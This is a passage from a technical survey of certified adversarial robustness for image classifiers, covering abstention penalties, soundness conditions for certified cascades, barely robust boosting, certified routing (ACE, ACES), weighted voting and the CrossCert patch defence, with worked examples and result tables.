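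Chen and colleagues therefore let the penalty for a rejection depend on the size of the change. A system should label slightly altered images correctly, but may reject heavily altered ones. For a fraction α between 0 and 1, they count an image as an error if some change of up to αε leads to a wrong label or a rejection, or if some change of up to ε leads to a wrong label. With α = 0 this is Tramèr's measure, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary robust error, which counts every rejection as a mistake. One can use the curve of this error against α to compute the expected loss for any rejection penalty that falls from 1 to 0 as the change grows to ε.

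Their main theorem concerns a two-class system that rejects every input within δε of the decision boundary of some classifier F. Its error at α is at most F's ordinary robust error at the distance

ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }.

The two terms correspond to the attacker's two options. To force a rejection with a change of αε, the attacker has to get within δε of the boundary, so x must start within (α + δ)ε of it. To obtain a wrong label, the attacker has to get δε past the boundary with a change of ε, so x must start within (1 − δ)ε of it. A wider rejection band makes wrong labels harder to obtain and rejections easier to force. The bound is tight, since for some data no system does better. With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, ε′ is ε/2, which gives the factor of two in Theorem 5.

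Like Laidlaw and Feizi, Chen and colleagues approximate this system on real images by attacking each input it receives, so their version has no guarantee either. They tested it with attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. Rejecting an image counted as a full error if the change to it was at most a twentieth of ε, and as no error if the change was larger. The average loss was 0.429, compared with 0.500 for the best earlier method and 1.000 for CCAT.

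A margin certifier would supply the guarantee for any number of classes. Suppose ε is 144/255 in the ℓ2 norm and δ is 1/4, so that the system rejects every input it cannot certify at 36/255. If α is 1/2, then ε′ is 108/255. The largest network of Hu and colleagues certifies 55.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images at that radius. The system labels each of those images correctly after any change of up to 72/255, and either labels it correctly or rejects it after any larger change up to 144/255.

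## Conditions under which a cascade keeps its guarantee

A cascade can issue false certificates, but at many inputs its label does stay the same throughout the ε-ball. Two conditions are enough to prove this, or nearly this, for a given natural input. Condition A requires every stage to give the same label at that input, and condition B requires one stage to be robust at twice the radius. Both follow from Lemma 3 of Blum and colleagues, who do not state them in this form.

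The lemma is about a single classifier F. Define a new classifier G that answers at z only if F gives the same label to every input within ε of z, and that returns ⊥ otherwise. Blum and colleagues call G a selective classifier. It behaves like a stage with an exact certifier that abstains wherever the certifier returns no. For a natural input x and any z within ε of x, the lemma states that:

- G(z) is either F(x) or ⊥.
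- If F gives one label throughout the ball of radius 2ε around x, then G(z) = F(x).

The first statement holds because x is within ε of z. The second holds because every input within ε of z is within 2ε of x, so F gives all these inputs the same label.

Blum and colleagues prove the lemma for any kind of alteration. The general version replaces the ball of radius 2ε with the set of natural inputs that an attacker could turn into the same altered input as x. Montasser's *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes robustness on this larger set as robustness to twice the adversary's power.

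### Condition A: every stage gives the same label

Suppose every stage has a sound certifier and assigns x the label y, and the cascade abstains (returns ⊥) when no certifier returns yes. Then the cascade returns y or ⊥ at every z within ε of x.

To prove this, suppose the cascade returns a label at z. Some stage j supplied the label, and that stage's certifier returned yes at z. Since x is within ε of z, soundness gives F_j(z) = F_j(x) = y.

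Condition A rules out takeovers, which can happen only if a stage already disagrees at x. It doesn't require any stage to have a certificate at x. An attacker may still be able to make all the certifiers return no, and then the cascade abstains.

One can check the condition on a labelled test set by counting the images that every stage labels correctly. An attacker who stays within ε of such an image can obtain the correct label or an abstention, but never a wrong label. The count may be low for cascades trained in sequence. In the six-stage MNIST cascade, the unweighted vote is right on only 61.68 per cent of natural digits, so the stages can all be right on at most that share.

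### Condition B: one stage is certified at twice the radius

Suppose some stage k predicts the label y at x with a certificate for radius 2ε, and every earlier stage also predicts y at x. Then the cascade returns y at every point z within ε of x.

The proof follows the cascade at z. Stage k gives y throughout the ball of radius 2ε around x, which contains the ball of radius ε around z, so its certifier returns yes at z. The cascade therefore stops at stage k or earlier. If it stops at stage k, it returns y. If it stops at an earlier stage i, that stage's certifier returned yes at z, so F_i(z) = F_i(x) = y by soundness.

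If k is the first stage, there are no earlier stages to agree with it, so the certificate at 2ε is enough.

The proof doesn't require x to be a natural input. A cascade could therefore still choose its answer using certificates at ε, but certify that answer only where condition B holds. This certificate would be sound for the whole cascade, so if the cascade issued it for a received input, the natural input would get the same label. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Mangal and colleagues, which concerns cascades that reuse a stage's certificate at ε as their own. With a margin certifier, the extra check takes almost no computation, because the certifier has already computed the radius and only has to compare it with 2ε as well as ε.

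### The conditions on a number line

Let ε = 1 again, with exact certifiers and abstention as the fallback. Stage 0 labels inputs below 2 as A and all others as B, so it certifies its label below 1 and from 3 on. Stage 1 labels inputs below 3 as A and all others as B, so it certifies its label below 2 and from 4 on. The cascade therefore returns A below 2, abstains from 2 up to 3, and returns B from 3 on.

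The table shows which conditions hold at each natural input and what an attacker can obtain by moving that input by up to 1. Each range includes its lower endpoint.

| Natural input | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Conditions that hold | Outputs an attacker can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | A | A | A and B | label A |
| 1 to 2 | A | A | A only | label A or ⊥ |
| 2 to 3 | B | A | neither | label A, label B or ⊥ |
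| 3 to 4 | B | B | A only | label B or ⊥ |
| 4 and above | B | B | A and B | label B |

At the input 0.5, for example, stage 1 outputs A on the whole ball of radius 2, from −1.5 to 2.5, and stage 0 also outputs A at 0.5. Condition B holds, even though stage 0 is not robust at the doubled radius because its boundary, at 2, lies inside that ball.

In this example the two conditions describe the cascade exactly, but in general condition B is stricter than necessary. Suppose stage 0 gives A below 1.5 and B at or above it, while stage 1 gives B below −1.5 and A at or above it. At the input 0, neither stage is robust at radius 2. But stage 0 certifies A at every altered input below 0.5, and stage 1 certifies A at every altered input from −0.5 up, so the cascade returns A throughout the ball. Condition B doesn't cover cases like this, where different stages certify the same label on different parts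 of the ball.

### If the last stage answers by default

Condition A preserves the guarantee only if the cascade abstains when neither certifier returns yes. If stage 1 in the table instead answers without a certificate, as in the definition of Mangal and colleagues, the cascade returns label A for every input below 3. At the natural input 3.5, both stages return B and stage 0 certifies it. But an attacker who changes the input to 2.8 gets an uncertified A from stage 1, so agreement at the natural input no longer rules out a wrong label.

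Condition A is enough if we also require the last stage to be locally robust at x with radius ε. Every certified answer in the ball is then y by soundness, and every default answer is y because the last stage gives y throughout the ball. This version doesn't need the doubled radius or abstention. But it covers only inputs at which the last stage is robust by itself, so we cannot use it to show that a cascade is more robust than its last stage.

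Condition B holds with either fallback, because some stage always certifies an answer before the cascade reaches the fallback.

### What condition B requires of the certifier

The proof of condition B assumes that if the certifier of stage k succeeds at x with radius 2ε, it also succeeds with radius ε at every point z within ε of x. Success at x guarantees that the stage is robust at z with radius ε, but an incomplete certifier may fail to prove it.

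Exact certifiers meet this requirement because they return yes wherever the stage is robust. Margin certifiers that use one valid Lipschitz constant for all inputs also meet it, because moving the input by ε shrinks the certified radius by at most ε.

Interval certifiers for ℓ∞ changes meet the requirement because narrowing the range of inputs never widens the range at any later unit, a property called inclusion isotonicity. The ball around z lies inside the ball of twice the radius around x, so every interval computed for z lies inside the corresponding interval for x.

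Linear bounds can lack this property because the certifier fits its lines to the region it is examining. For a ReLU unit whose input v ranges from a negative l to a positive u, it bounds max(v, 0) from below by a line through the origin. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method called Fast-Lin, in which this line has slope u/(u − l), the same as the line that bounds max(v, 0) from above. The certifier of Wong and colleagues uses an equivalent line.

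A small example shows how the proof can then fail. Let the input be a single number v, let ε = 0.5, and let the margin be

max(v, 0) − v/2 + 0.03,

which is never below 0.03. At the input 0, the doubled ball runs from −1 to 1 and the slope is 0.5. The lower line v/2 cancels the term −v/2, so the certifier finds a worst-case margin of 0.03 and returns yes. At 0.25, the ball of radius ε runs from −0.25 to 0.75 and the slope is 0.75. The bound is now v/4 + 0.03, which falls to about −0.03 at the left end, so the certifier returns no. It has proved the claim for a large region and failed to prove it for a smaller region inside it.

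CROWN, a widely used certifier described in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), also fits two lines to each such unit, and their slopes can differ. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that CROWN is not inclusion isotonic either, but proves that for fully connected ReLU networks, CROWN's bounds lie within those of a looser method that is inclusion isotonic. This suggests that one can still use condition B by checking the doubled radius with the looser method and running the cascade with CROWN. If the looser method succeeds at x with radius 2ε, it also succeeds at z with radius ε, and so does CROWN, because its bounds are at least as tight.

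Certifiers that rely on random samples can also fail the requirement because of sampling error. A randomized smoothing certifier that knew the vote shares exactly would meet it, because moving the input by a distance d would reduce the radius by at most d. In practice, the certifier draws new samples at z and uses a cautious estimate. If the exact radius at x is barely 2ε, the exact radius at z can be as low as ε, and an estimate that must be safe with 99.9 per cent confidence will then almost always fall below ε. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) measures how such estimates reduce the average radius and the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the number of samples is limited. Requiring a radius somewhat above 2ε at x leaves room for the error, but the guarantee at z remains probabilistic.

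If a certifier lacks the required property, its certificates are still sound, but stage k may return "no" at z and let a later stage answer. Condition A still limits the damage if the later stages also give y at x and the cascade's fallback is to abstain.

### Cascades of barely robust classifiers

Blum and colleagues developed the lemma for a question about training. If a learning algorithm produces classifiers that are accurate but each robust on only a small share of natural inputs, say 10 per cent, can we combine several of them into a system that is robust on 90 per cent?

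Blum and colleagues call such an algorithm a barely robust learner and describe it with two numbers, β and ε′. Its classifier must give one label throughout the ball of radius 2ε around at least a share β of natural inputs, and must mislabel at most a share ε′ of natural inputs (ε′ is an error rate, not a distance). The learner must achieve both with high probability over its training sample, for any distribution of natural inputs in which the true label never changes within distance ε of an input. Blum and colleagues consider this assumption about labels realistic for images because others have found that the classes in datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are some distance apart.

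Their procedure, β-RoBoost, builds a cascade as follows:

1. Train the first classifier on natural inputs drawn from the full distribution.
2. Keep only the inputs at which no classifier so far is robust at 2ε.
3. Train the next classifier on inputs of that kind, and repeat for T rounds or until such inputs are very rare.
4. Turn each classifier into its selective version and arrange them in the order of training.

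Wong and colleagues also trained each stage on the examples left over from earlier stages, but they removed examples certified at ε rather than 2ε.

The robust risk of the finished cascade is the share of natural inputs x for which some z within ε does not get the correct label. Blum and colleagues prove that it is at most

ε′/β + (1 − β)^T.

The second term bounds the share of inputs at which no stage is robust at 2ε. The first stage leaves at most a share 1 − β of the inputs uncovered, and each later stage covers at least a share β of those that remain. The proof counts any inputs still uncovered after T rounds as errors.

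The first term bounds the wrong labels. Suppose stage t gives a wrong label at z. All earlier stages abstained at z, so none of them is robust at 2ε around x. At most a share (1 − β)^(t−1) of inputs meet this condition. By the lemma, stage t is also wrong at x, which happens for at most a share ε′ of the inputs that reach its round of training. Stage t therefore adds at most ε′(1 − β)^(t−1) to the risk, and the sum over all stages is at most ε′/β.

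For a target risk r, Blum and colleagues set T = ln(2/r)/β and ε′ = βr/2, which makes each of the bound's two terms at most r/2. With β = 0.1 and r = 0.1, T is ln(20)/0.1, which rounds up to 30 stages, and each stage may be wrong on at most 0.005 of the natural inputs in its round. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.9^30 ≈ 0.092. Up to 35 per cent of inputs may still be uncovered after 10 stages, and up to 12 per cent after 20. The formula for the total number of samples gives 4T/r = 1,200 times as many as one stage needs, because the later rounds discard most of the samples they draw.

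An error of half a per cent is a strict requirement. The largest CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues mislabels 7.3 per cent of natural images, and that figure covers all the test images, whereas the later stages of a cascade are left with the difficult ones. Blum and colleagues relax the requirement by adding a second layer of training. A short cascade first brings the robust risk down to a third, and a majority vote over several such cascades then lowers it to any target. Each classifier may have an error of β/6, or about 1.7 per cent in the example, however low the target is. They leave open whether the permitted error has to depend on β. Another variant needs few labelled inputs because a first classifier labels the rest, but the learner then has to tolerate some wrong labels in its training data.

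### Why robustness at the original radius is not enough

Theorem 8 of Blum and colleagues (Theorem 6 in the conference version) shows that one cannot simply drop the doubled radius. They construct a problem in which a learner makes no errors on natural inputs and is robust at the original radius on half of them on average, yet no algorithm can guarantee a robust risk below one half.

The construction has infinitely many groups of three points. Group n consists of a positive point (n, 1), a negative point (n, −1) and a middle point (n, 0). An attacker can move either outer point to the middle. The classifiers considered all label the outer points correctly and differ only in how they label the middle points. In each group, only the outer point whose label matches the middle point's true label can occur as a natural input.

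A learner that tosses a coin for every middle point needs no data. It labels every natural input correctly, and labels each group's middle point correctly with probability one half. Improving on this would require learning which outer point occurs in each group, and examples from some groups give no information about the others.

At the doubled radius, this learner isn't robust anywhere. Perturbations can move both outer points to the same middle point, so robustness at that radius would require the outer points to have the same label, but every classifier under consideration labels them differently. The selective versions all abstain at the middle points, and adding more of these versions to a cascade doesn't help.

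The theorem applies when β is at most one half. Earlier work had already shown that a majority vote can raise robustness if a learner is robust at the original radius on more than half of the inputs, and stays so when training gives the difficult inputs more weight. Each classifier is then both correct and robust more than half the time, which is what ordinary boosting requires.

Blum and colleagues also prove a converse. Any algorithm that learns a two-class problem with robust risk r below a quarter can be turned into a barely robust learner with β = (1 − r)/2 and natural error 2r. The construction takes the more frequent label and extends it to every point within 2ε of an input where the original classifier gives that label robustly. The resulting classifier is robust at 2ε for inputs with that label, which covers about half of all inputs. With ten classes and r = 0.1, the same method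 gives β = 0.09. Robustness at the doubled radius on a small share of inputs is therefore both necessary and sufficient for robust learning.

### Do the two papers contradict each other?

Mangal and colleagues call the certification of cascades unsound, and give the cascades of Wong and colleagues and of Blum and colleagues as examples. Blum and colleagues prove that their cascade is robust. Both results are correct because they concern different claims.

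The theorem of Mangal and colleagues is about the certificate for an individual input. A selective classifier is a stage with an exact certifier, so their counterexample applies to it unchanged. An answer other than ⊥ therefore does not prove that the whole cascade is robust at that input.

Blum and colleagues bound an average over natural inputs. In the worked example, they allow up to 9.2 per cent of natural inputs to fail, and the cascade's output does not show which ones. At most 9.2 per cent of natural inputs can have a false certificate, because if the cascade gives different labels at x and at some z in the ball, at least one label is wrong, so x already counts towards the robust risk.

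The attack on the released MNIST cascades for ℓ∞ changes found false certificates for more than 80 per cent of the certified digits. This is consistent with the bound, because Wong and colleagues trained for the radius ε and nothing kept the natural error of the later stages low. If those stages are close to constant functions, as Mangal and colleagues suspect, ε′ is large and the bound is useless even when β is high. The theory of Blum and colleagues therefore doesn't justify the published CRA of these cascades.

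### What the doubled radius costs

Condition B requires robustness at 2ε for a result that a single classifier achieves with robustness at ε. A cascade's later stages therefore have to make up for what it loses by meeting this stricter requirement.

The loss is often large. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reports the certified accuracy of several smoothing methods on 500 CIFAR-10 test images. With noise of σ = 0.25, its best method, an ensemble of three networks, reaches 70.0 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 61.4 per cent at 0.50. If we use that ensemble as the first stage of a cascade for ε = 0.25 and ignore sampling error, Condition B covers 61.4 per cent of the images, and later stages have to add 8.6 points to match the ensemble alone.

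For ε = 0.50, this stage contributes nothing to the cascade, because every method in the comparison has zero certified accuracy at 1.00. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that a smoothing certifier with a limited number of samples cannot prove a radius much above 4σ. More noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy. In that paper's experiments, increasing σ from 0.12 to 3.00 raised the average radius of correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images from 0.34 to 1.80 but reduced the share of images labelled correctly. Raising β in this way also raises ε′, which must be small for the risk bound.

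The ℓ∞ networks of Wong and colleagues show the same conflict. Their best small CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 2/255 has a CRA of 46.43 per cent and a natural accuracy of 60.86 per cent. For a radius of 8/255, the figures are 20.58 and 27.60 per cent.

*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several smoothing certifiers to one network and takes the largest radius. This is sound because all the certificates concern the same classifier, and it takes little extra computation because the certifiers share their samples. Blum and colleagues suggest halving the radius from one stage to the next, so that inputs the first stage cannot protect at the full radius are still protected at a smaller one. The stages with larger radii have to come first. Otherwise, a stage with a small radius could answer at a heavily altered input, and its certificate might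 not cover the natural input.

Montasser tested β-RoBoost on two small two-class problems, using linear classifiers, for which the robust radius can be computed exactly. Two rounds raised the robust accuracy from 84.78 to 89.86 per cent on a synthetic dataset. For telling odd from even MNIST digits, it rose from 73.9 to 80.05 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and from 48.1 to 70.12 per cent at a radius of 1. A single linear classifier is a weak baseline, so these gains provide little evidence about deep networks. Each later network would have to be accurate on the images where all its predecessors failed, and robust at twice the radius on a fair share of them. Blum and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine whether existing training methods can do this.

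## Sound alternatives: certified routing, voting and cross-checking

A cascade that satisfies condition B has a sound certificate at radius ε, but one of its stages must be robust at 2ε. Other ways of combining classifiers need robustness only at ε. One is to certify the component that decides which classifier answers. Another is to run every classifier on every input and combine their labels by a rule that ignores the certificates.

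### Certifying the router as well

Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combine a large, accurate network G, which has no certificate, with a smaller certified network F. For each input, a router S outputs 1 to choose F or 0 to choose G. Their system, ACE, returns

H(z) = S(z) · F(z) + (1 − S(z)) · G(z),

which is F(z) when S(z) = 1 and G(z) when S(z) = 0. Nobody has to retrain G, so one can add F and S to any existing network.

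Where the router S chooses F, both S and F need a certificate. If only F is certified, an attacker may still be able to reach G, as with an uncertified detector. If only S is certified, F is guaranteed to answer throughout the ball, but F's label may change. If both are certified, H is constant within the smaller of the two certified radii.

The number-line example in which the certified stage passes inputs to the next stage shows how ACE differs from a cascade. F gives A below 2 and B from 2 on, G always gives B, and ε = 1. The cascade uses F wherever F certifies A, which is below 1. Suppose ACE's router also selects F (S = 1) below 1 and G (S = 0) elsewhere. Both systems then give A below 1 and B from 1 on. But because S changes at 1, even an exact certifier can certify the choice of F only below 0, so ACE certifies A only there. The cascade also certifies A from 0 up to 1, where an attacker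 can move the input to 1 or beyond and change the label to B.

With this router, ACE certifies A on a smaller range than F does alone. The router depends on F's certificate, so certifying the router at ε amounts to certifying F at 2ε, which is condition B. A router whose boundary doesn't depend on F's certificate avoids this loss. If S = 1 for inputs below 3, its choice of F is certified below 2, and ACE certifies A everywhere below 1, as F does. But F also answers from 1 to 3, where it has no certificate and G may be more accurate.

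### Routing with randomized smoothing

Horváth and colleagues built a version called ACES, in which randomized smoothing certifies both the router and F. The router measures how uncertain F's base network is by converting the network's class scores into probabilities and computing their entropy, scaled from 0 (all the probability is on one class) to 1 (all classes are equally likely). On each noisy copy of the image, the router votes for F if the entropy is at most a threshold θ, and for G otherwise.

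To certify an image, ACES does the following:

1. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the router's majority choice and F's most frequent label.
2. It uses 100,000 more to compute p_S and p_F, lower bounds on the probabilities of that choice and that label.
3. If the choice is F and both bounds exceed one half, it returns F's label with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(min(p_S, p_F)).
4. If the choice is G and p_S is at least one half, it returns G's label with radius 0.
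5. If the router's vote is inconclusive, it returns a label only if F's vote is conclusive and G gives the same label. The radius is again 0.
6. Otherwise it abstains.

Step 5 is safe because the system's true output is either F's label or G's, and here these two labels are the same. The step does not justify a positive radius, because G may give a different label on a nearby input.

With σ = 0.5, suppose p_F is 0.99 and p_S is 0.9. F alone would have a certified radius of about 1.16, but ACES certifies only 0.64 because a larger perturbation might change the router's choice. For a radius of 1, both bounds must be at least 0.977.

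Each bound can be wrong by chance. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so Horváth and colleagues allow α/2 for each to keep the total at α. With α = 0.001, σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 copies in agreement, this lowers the largest provable radius only slightly, from about 1.91 to 1.89.

### What certified routing gains on ImageNet

The table shows results for ACES at σ = 0.5, with a ResNet50 as F and the more accurate EfficientNet-B7 as G. The certified selection rate is the share of images for which the router provably chooses F everywhere within the radius. All figures except θ are percentages.

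| Threshold θ | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 1.0 | Certified selection rate, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (G always answers) | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 35.8 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 39.2 | 62.8 |
| 1.0 (F always answers) | 57.2 | 42.2 | 100.0 |

A low threshold θ gives most of the gain in certified accuracy. Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 adds 28.2 points of certified accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 3.4 points. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 adds only 3.0 points of certified accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 11.6 points.

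Certified accuracy cannot exceed the certified selection rate, because ACES certifies a label only where the router's choice of F is certified too. At θ = 0.1 the two are close, with certified accuracy at 28.2 per cent and the selection rate at 31.8 per cent. Between θ = 0.3 and θ = 1.0, the selection rate rises by 37.2 points but certified accuracy rises by only 3.0, so F can certify a correct label for very few of the images that the router adds. Low entropy is evidently a good sign that F can certify an image correctly.

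The 80.0 per cent is accuracy on natural images only. ACES has no proof at radius 1 for 51.8 of those 80 points, and most of these labels come from G, which has no protection. But ACES returns the radius with the label, so a user can tell which answers are safe. If the radius at a received image z is above ε, H gives the same label at the natural image x. This inference holds because the certificate covers the router, but it fails for a cascade.

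The test used 500 images, so the 28.2 per cent figure has a margin of error of about four points. The computation took 23.8 hours on one graphics card, or nearly three minutes per image, though this included more than 100 values of θ. A large G adds little computing time, because G runs once per image while F runs about 100,000 times.

The best kind of router seems to depend on the certifier. Müller and colleagues, who used deterministic certifiers, got much better results from a separately trained router than from an entropy threshold. Horváth and colleagues, who used smoothing, found the entropy threshold more effective. The entropy threshold also lets an operator change θ without rerunning either network.

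### A vote with a sound certificate

Certified routing requires access to the router, because the router itself must be certified. Mangal and colleagues wanted to keep the modularity of cascades, which use only the label and certificate that each classifier returns for the received input, so they replaced the cascade with a weighted vote. Each classifier has a fixed weight, and the weights sum to 1. The system returns the label with the largest total weight, whether or not the votes for it are certified.

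The certificates matter only when the system computes its own certificate. Let V(y) be the total weight of the classifiers that return label y with a yes, and let U be the total weight of all classifiers that return a no. The vote for y is certified if

V(y) > U + V(k) for every other label k.

To prove that this is sound, take any z within ε of x:

1. Every classifier that certified y at x still gives y at z, so the total for y at z is at least V(y).
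2. Classifiers that certified some other label at x keep that label. Only the uncertified ones can switch to k, so the total for k at z is at most U + V(k).
3. V(y) is greater than U + V(k), so y wins at z too.

Suppose five classifiers have equal weights of 0.2. Three certify "ship", one certifies "truck", and one returns "ship" without a certificate. The certified weight for "ship", V(ship), is 0.6. This exceeds the uncertified weight plus the certified weight for "truck", U + V(truck), which is 0.4, so the vote is certified. If one of the three loses its certificate, V(ship) falls to 0.4 and U + V(truck) rises to 0.6. The vote is then no longer certified, even though four of the five classifiers still return "ship".

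A vote can be certified without a certified majority. If two classifiers certify "ship" and the other three certify "truck", "cat" and "dog", the vote for "ship" is certified with 0.4 of the weight, because no attacker within ε can make the other three agree on one label. Apart from ties, however, no weaker condition would be sound for this vote. If U + V(k) exceeds V(y), there are sound classifiers that give exactly these outputs at x, but whose uncertified members all switch to k at the same neighbour and so outvote y.

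### Why a vote may count labels but not certificates

The vote's label at z depends only on the labels F_j(z). Certificates at x fix some of those labels throughout the ball, and the proof holds whatever values the others take. A cascade's label at z also depends on the certificates c_j(z), which no certificate at x fixes.

The same reasoning gives a sound certificate for any rule that computes its label from the members' labels alone. The procedure fixes the certified labels, tries every combination of values for the uncertified ones, and certifies the output if it never changes. Members may have different weights, but a member's weight must not depend on whether it has a certificate at the received input.

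A vote that counts only certified labels breaks this condition. In the takeover example, ε = 1, stage 0 changes from A to B at 0.5, and stage 1 changes from A to B at 3. At 1.4, the only certified label is A, from stage 1, and at 2.1 it is B, from stage 0. The vote would therefore certify different labels at two inputs only 0.7 apart, which is the same fault the cascade has.

Under the sound rule, a weighted vote between two classifiers cannot have a higher certified robust accuracy (CRA) than the better classifier alone. If one classifier has more than half the weight, the vote's labels and certificates are the same as that classifier's. If the weights are equal, the vote is certified only where both classifiers certify the same label.

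### When voting raises certified accuracy

Voting among three classifiers is enough to raise CRA. In a thought experiment by Mangal and colleagues, three equally weighted classifiers each label and certify 50 of 100 images correctly. Classifier 0 does so on images 0 to 49, classifier 1 on images 25 to 74, and classifier 2 on images 0 to 24 and 50 to 74. Each of the first 75 images therefore has two correct, certified votes, which the remaining classifier cannot outvote, so CRA rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

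The vote can certify at most 75 images correctly, however these three classifiers are arranged, because together they supply 150 correct certificates and each image needs two.

The gain depends on how the certified images overlap. If all three classifiers certify the same 50 images, CRA stays at 50 per cent. If no image has certificates from two classifiers, CRA drops to zero. Independence doesn't guarantee a gain either. If each classifier correctly certifies a random share p of the images, independently of the others, at least two do so on a share of 3p² − 2p³. This is about 65 per cent for p = 0.6, 50 per cent for p = 0.5, and only about 10 per cent for p = 0.2. An equal vote among independent classifiers would therefore lower CRA where it is already low, as on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

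### Voting with trained networks

Mangal and colleagues tried the rule on the networks from the cascades they had attacked, with equal weights and with weights learned to maximise CRA. They also tried it on sets of three networks they had trained independently on all the data. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Data, norm and ε | Members | Best single member: CRA | Equal vote: CRA | Learned weights: CRA |
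|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | six, trained in sequence | 95.54 | 0.01 | 95.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | four, trained in sequence | 52.65 | 18.07 | 52.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | three, trained in sequence | 20.58 | 10.78 | 19.00 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | three, trained independently | 95.61 | 95.56 | 95.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | three, trained independently | 46.43 | 43.48 | 42.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | three, trained independently | 46.05 | 37.07 | 42.12 |

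In the first row, the equal vote certifies one digit in 10,000. Voting depends on stages certifying the same images, and stages trained in sequence rarely do.

Learned weights avoid the collapse because one member decides every vote. In all 23 ensembles tested, that member received more than half the weight, usually over 99 per cent. In 19 of them, CRA equals that of the best single member. In the other four, it is lower by up to about four points because the learning procedure picked a weaker member. These four results contradict Mangal and colleagues' statement that learned weights make the vote no worse than the best single model.

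The procedure itself favours putting all the weight on one classifier. CRA changes in jumps as the weights change, so Mangal and colleagues maximise a smooth substitute, which is also higher when the winning margin is wider. In the 100-image example, the substitute is about 0.62 when one classifier has all the weight and 0.56 when the weights are equal, although the equal vote has the higher CRA.

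For ensembles of three, no choice of weights could have produced a worthwhile gain over the best single member. Either one classifier has more than half the weight and decides alone, or any two outweigh the third, as in an equal vote. The only exceptions are ties and images where the three certify three different labels. The equal vote had a lower CRA than the best single member in all eight independently trained ensembles. In the longer sequential ensembles, some combination of weights might do better than a single stage.

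Mangal and colleagues attribute the lack of gain after independent training to too much overlap between the members. This explanation fits the MNIST results, where the equal vote nearly matches the best member, but it cannot explain the nine-point loss in the last row, because identical members would have lost nothing. Those networks must certify somewhat different images, or differ in quality, so that the vote loses more certificates than it gains. The same vote raises natural accuracy from 54.39 to 57.40 per cent, so voting can improve labelling while making certification worse.

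Nobody has yet shown a trained ensemble that clearly beats its best member under this rule. Mangal and colleagues leave it to future work to train networks whose certified images overlap in the right way.

### Cross-checking two defences

A second classifier can also check the first. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea against adversarial patches. A patch attacker can change every pixel in one region of the picture, such as a small square, by any amount, but cannot change the rest. The set of all pictures the attacker can make this way replaces the ε-ball.

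Certified defences against patches are either recovery defences, which guarantee that every patched version of an image keeps the label of the natural image, or detection defences, which guarantee a warning whenever a patch changes the label. The two are difficult to combine because a typical detection defence warns whenever partly masked copies of the image get different labels. Those are the cases in which a recovery defence is needed, so the user would get a warning even when the recovered label is right.

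The basic version of CrossCert runs two recovery defences, R₁ and R₂, each with its own certificate. It returns R₁'s label and warns if R₂ gives a different one. At a natural image x, this provides two guarantees:

- If both defences certify the same label at x, every patched version gets that label without a warning. Neither defence can change its label, so they cannot start to disagree. Zhou and colleagues call this unwavering certification.
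- If R₂ certifies its label at x and R₁ gives the same label there, every patched version either keeps that label or triggers a warning. R₂'s label is fixed, so if R₁ changes its label, the two disagree.

These proofs don't depend on patches, so the scheme also works for ε-balls. In the takeover example, stage 0 is R₁ and stage 1 is R₂. At 0, both stages return A, and only stage 1 has a certificate. If an attacker moves the input to 0.8, stage 0 returns B but stage 1 still returns A, so the system returns B with a warning. At 1.6, where the cascade issued a false certificate for B, the stages also disagree, and the system again returns B with a warning.

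As in voting, the choice of classifier does not depend on a certificate. R₁ always supplies the label, and the basic warning depends only on whether the two labels match.

### How the full version certifies more images

The full version uses the internal workings of the two defences. R₁ is a modified form of PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the picture with masks chosen so that, for every possible patch, at least one mask hides it completely. It certifies an image if every copy with one or two masks gets the same label. When a mask hides the patch, the masked copy is identical to the natural picture with the same mask, so the attacker cannot affect its label.

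R₂ classifies many small pieces of the picture separately and returns the most frequent label. If a patch can touch at most Δ pieces, it can move at most Δ votes from the winner to the runner-up, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 2Δ votes. For example, if Δ = 2 and all five pieces are classified as "panda", a patch can at worst change the vote from 5–0 to 3–2.

Zhou and colleagues then work out, for each defence, which patch positions might produce which wrong labels without that defence raising a warning. A wrong label can escape the cross-check only if the same position could produce the same wrong label in both defences. If no position could do this, the system certifies that it will warn about every changed label. Suppose a patch in the top left corner could produce only the wrong label "truck" in R₁ and only the wrong label "cat" in R₂, and no other position could produce a wrong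 label in either without a warning. The system would certify this image, although neither defence could certify it alone.

PatchCleanser also needed a change so that it could raise a warning when its masked copies never produce a consistent label. The original procedure could reach this point even for a patched version of a certified image and still return the right label. The modified procedure tries the second mask on every masked copy, not just those that disagree with the majority, so a certified image never triggers the warning.

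### What cross-checking costs

The table shows the results with vision transformers, a common type of image network. Patch sizes are percentages of the image's pixels, and the other figures are percentages of test images that get the correct label and meet the condition. The last column is for ViP, another certified defence against patches.

| Data and patch size | Natural accuracy | R₁ alone: label guaranteed | Label guaranteed, no warning | Detection guaranteed | ViP: detection guaranteed |
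|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 81.73 | 61.86 | 44.68 | 67.84 | 73.98 |
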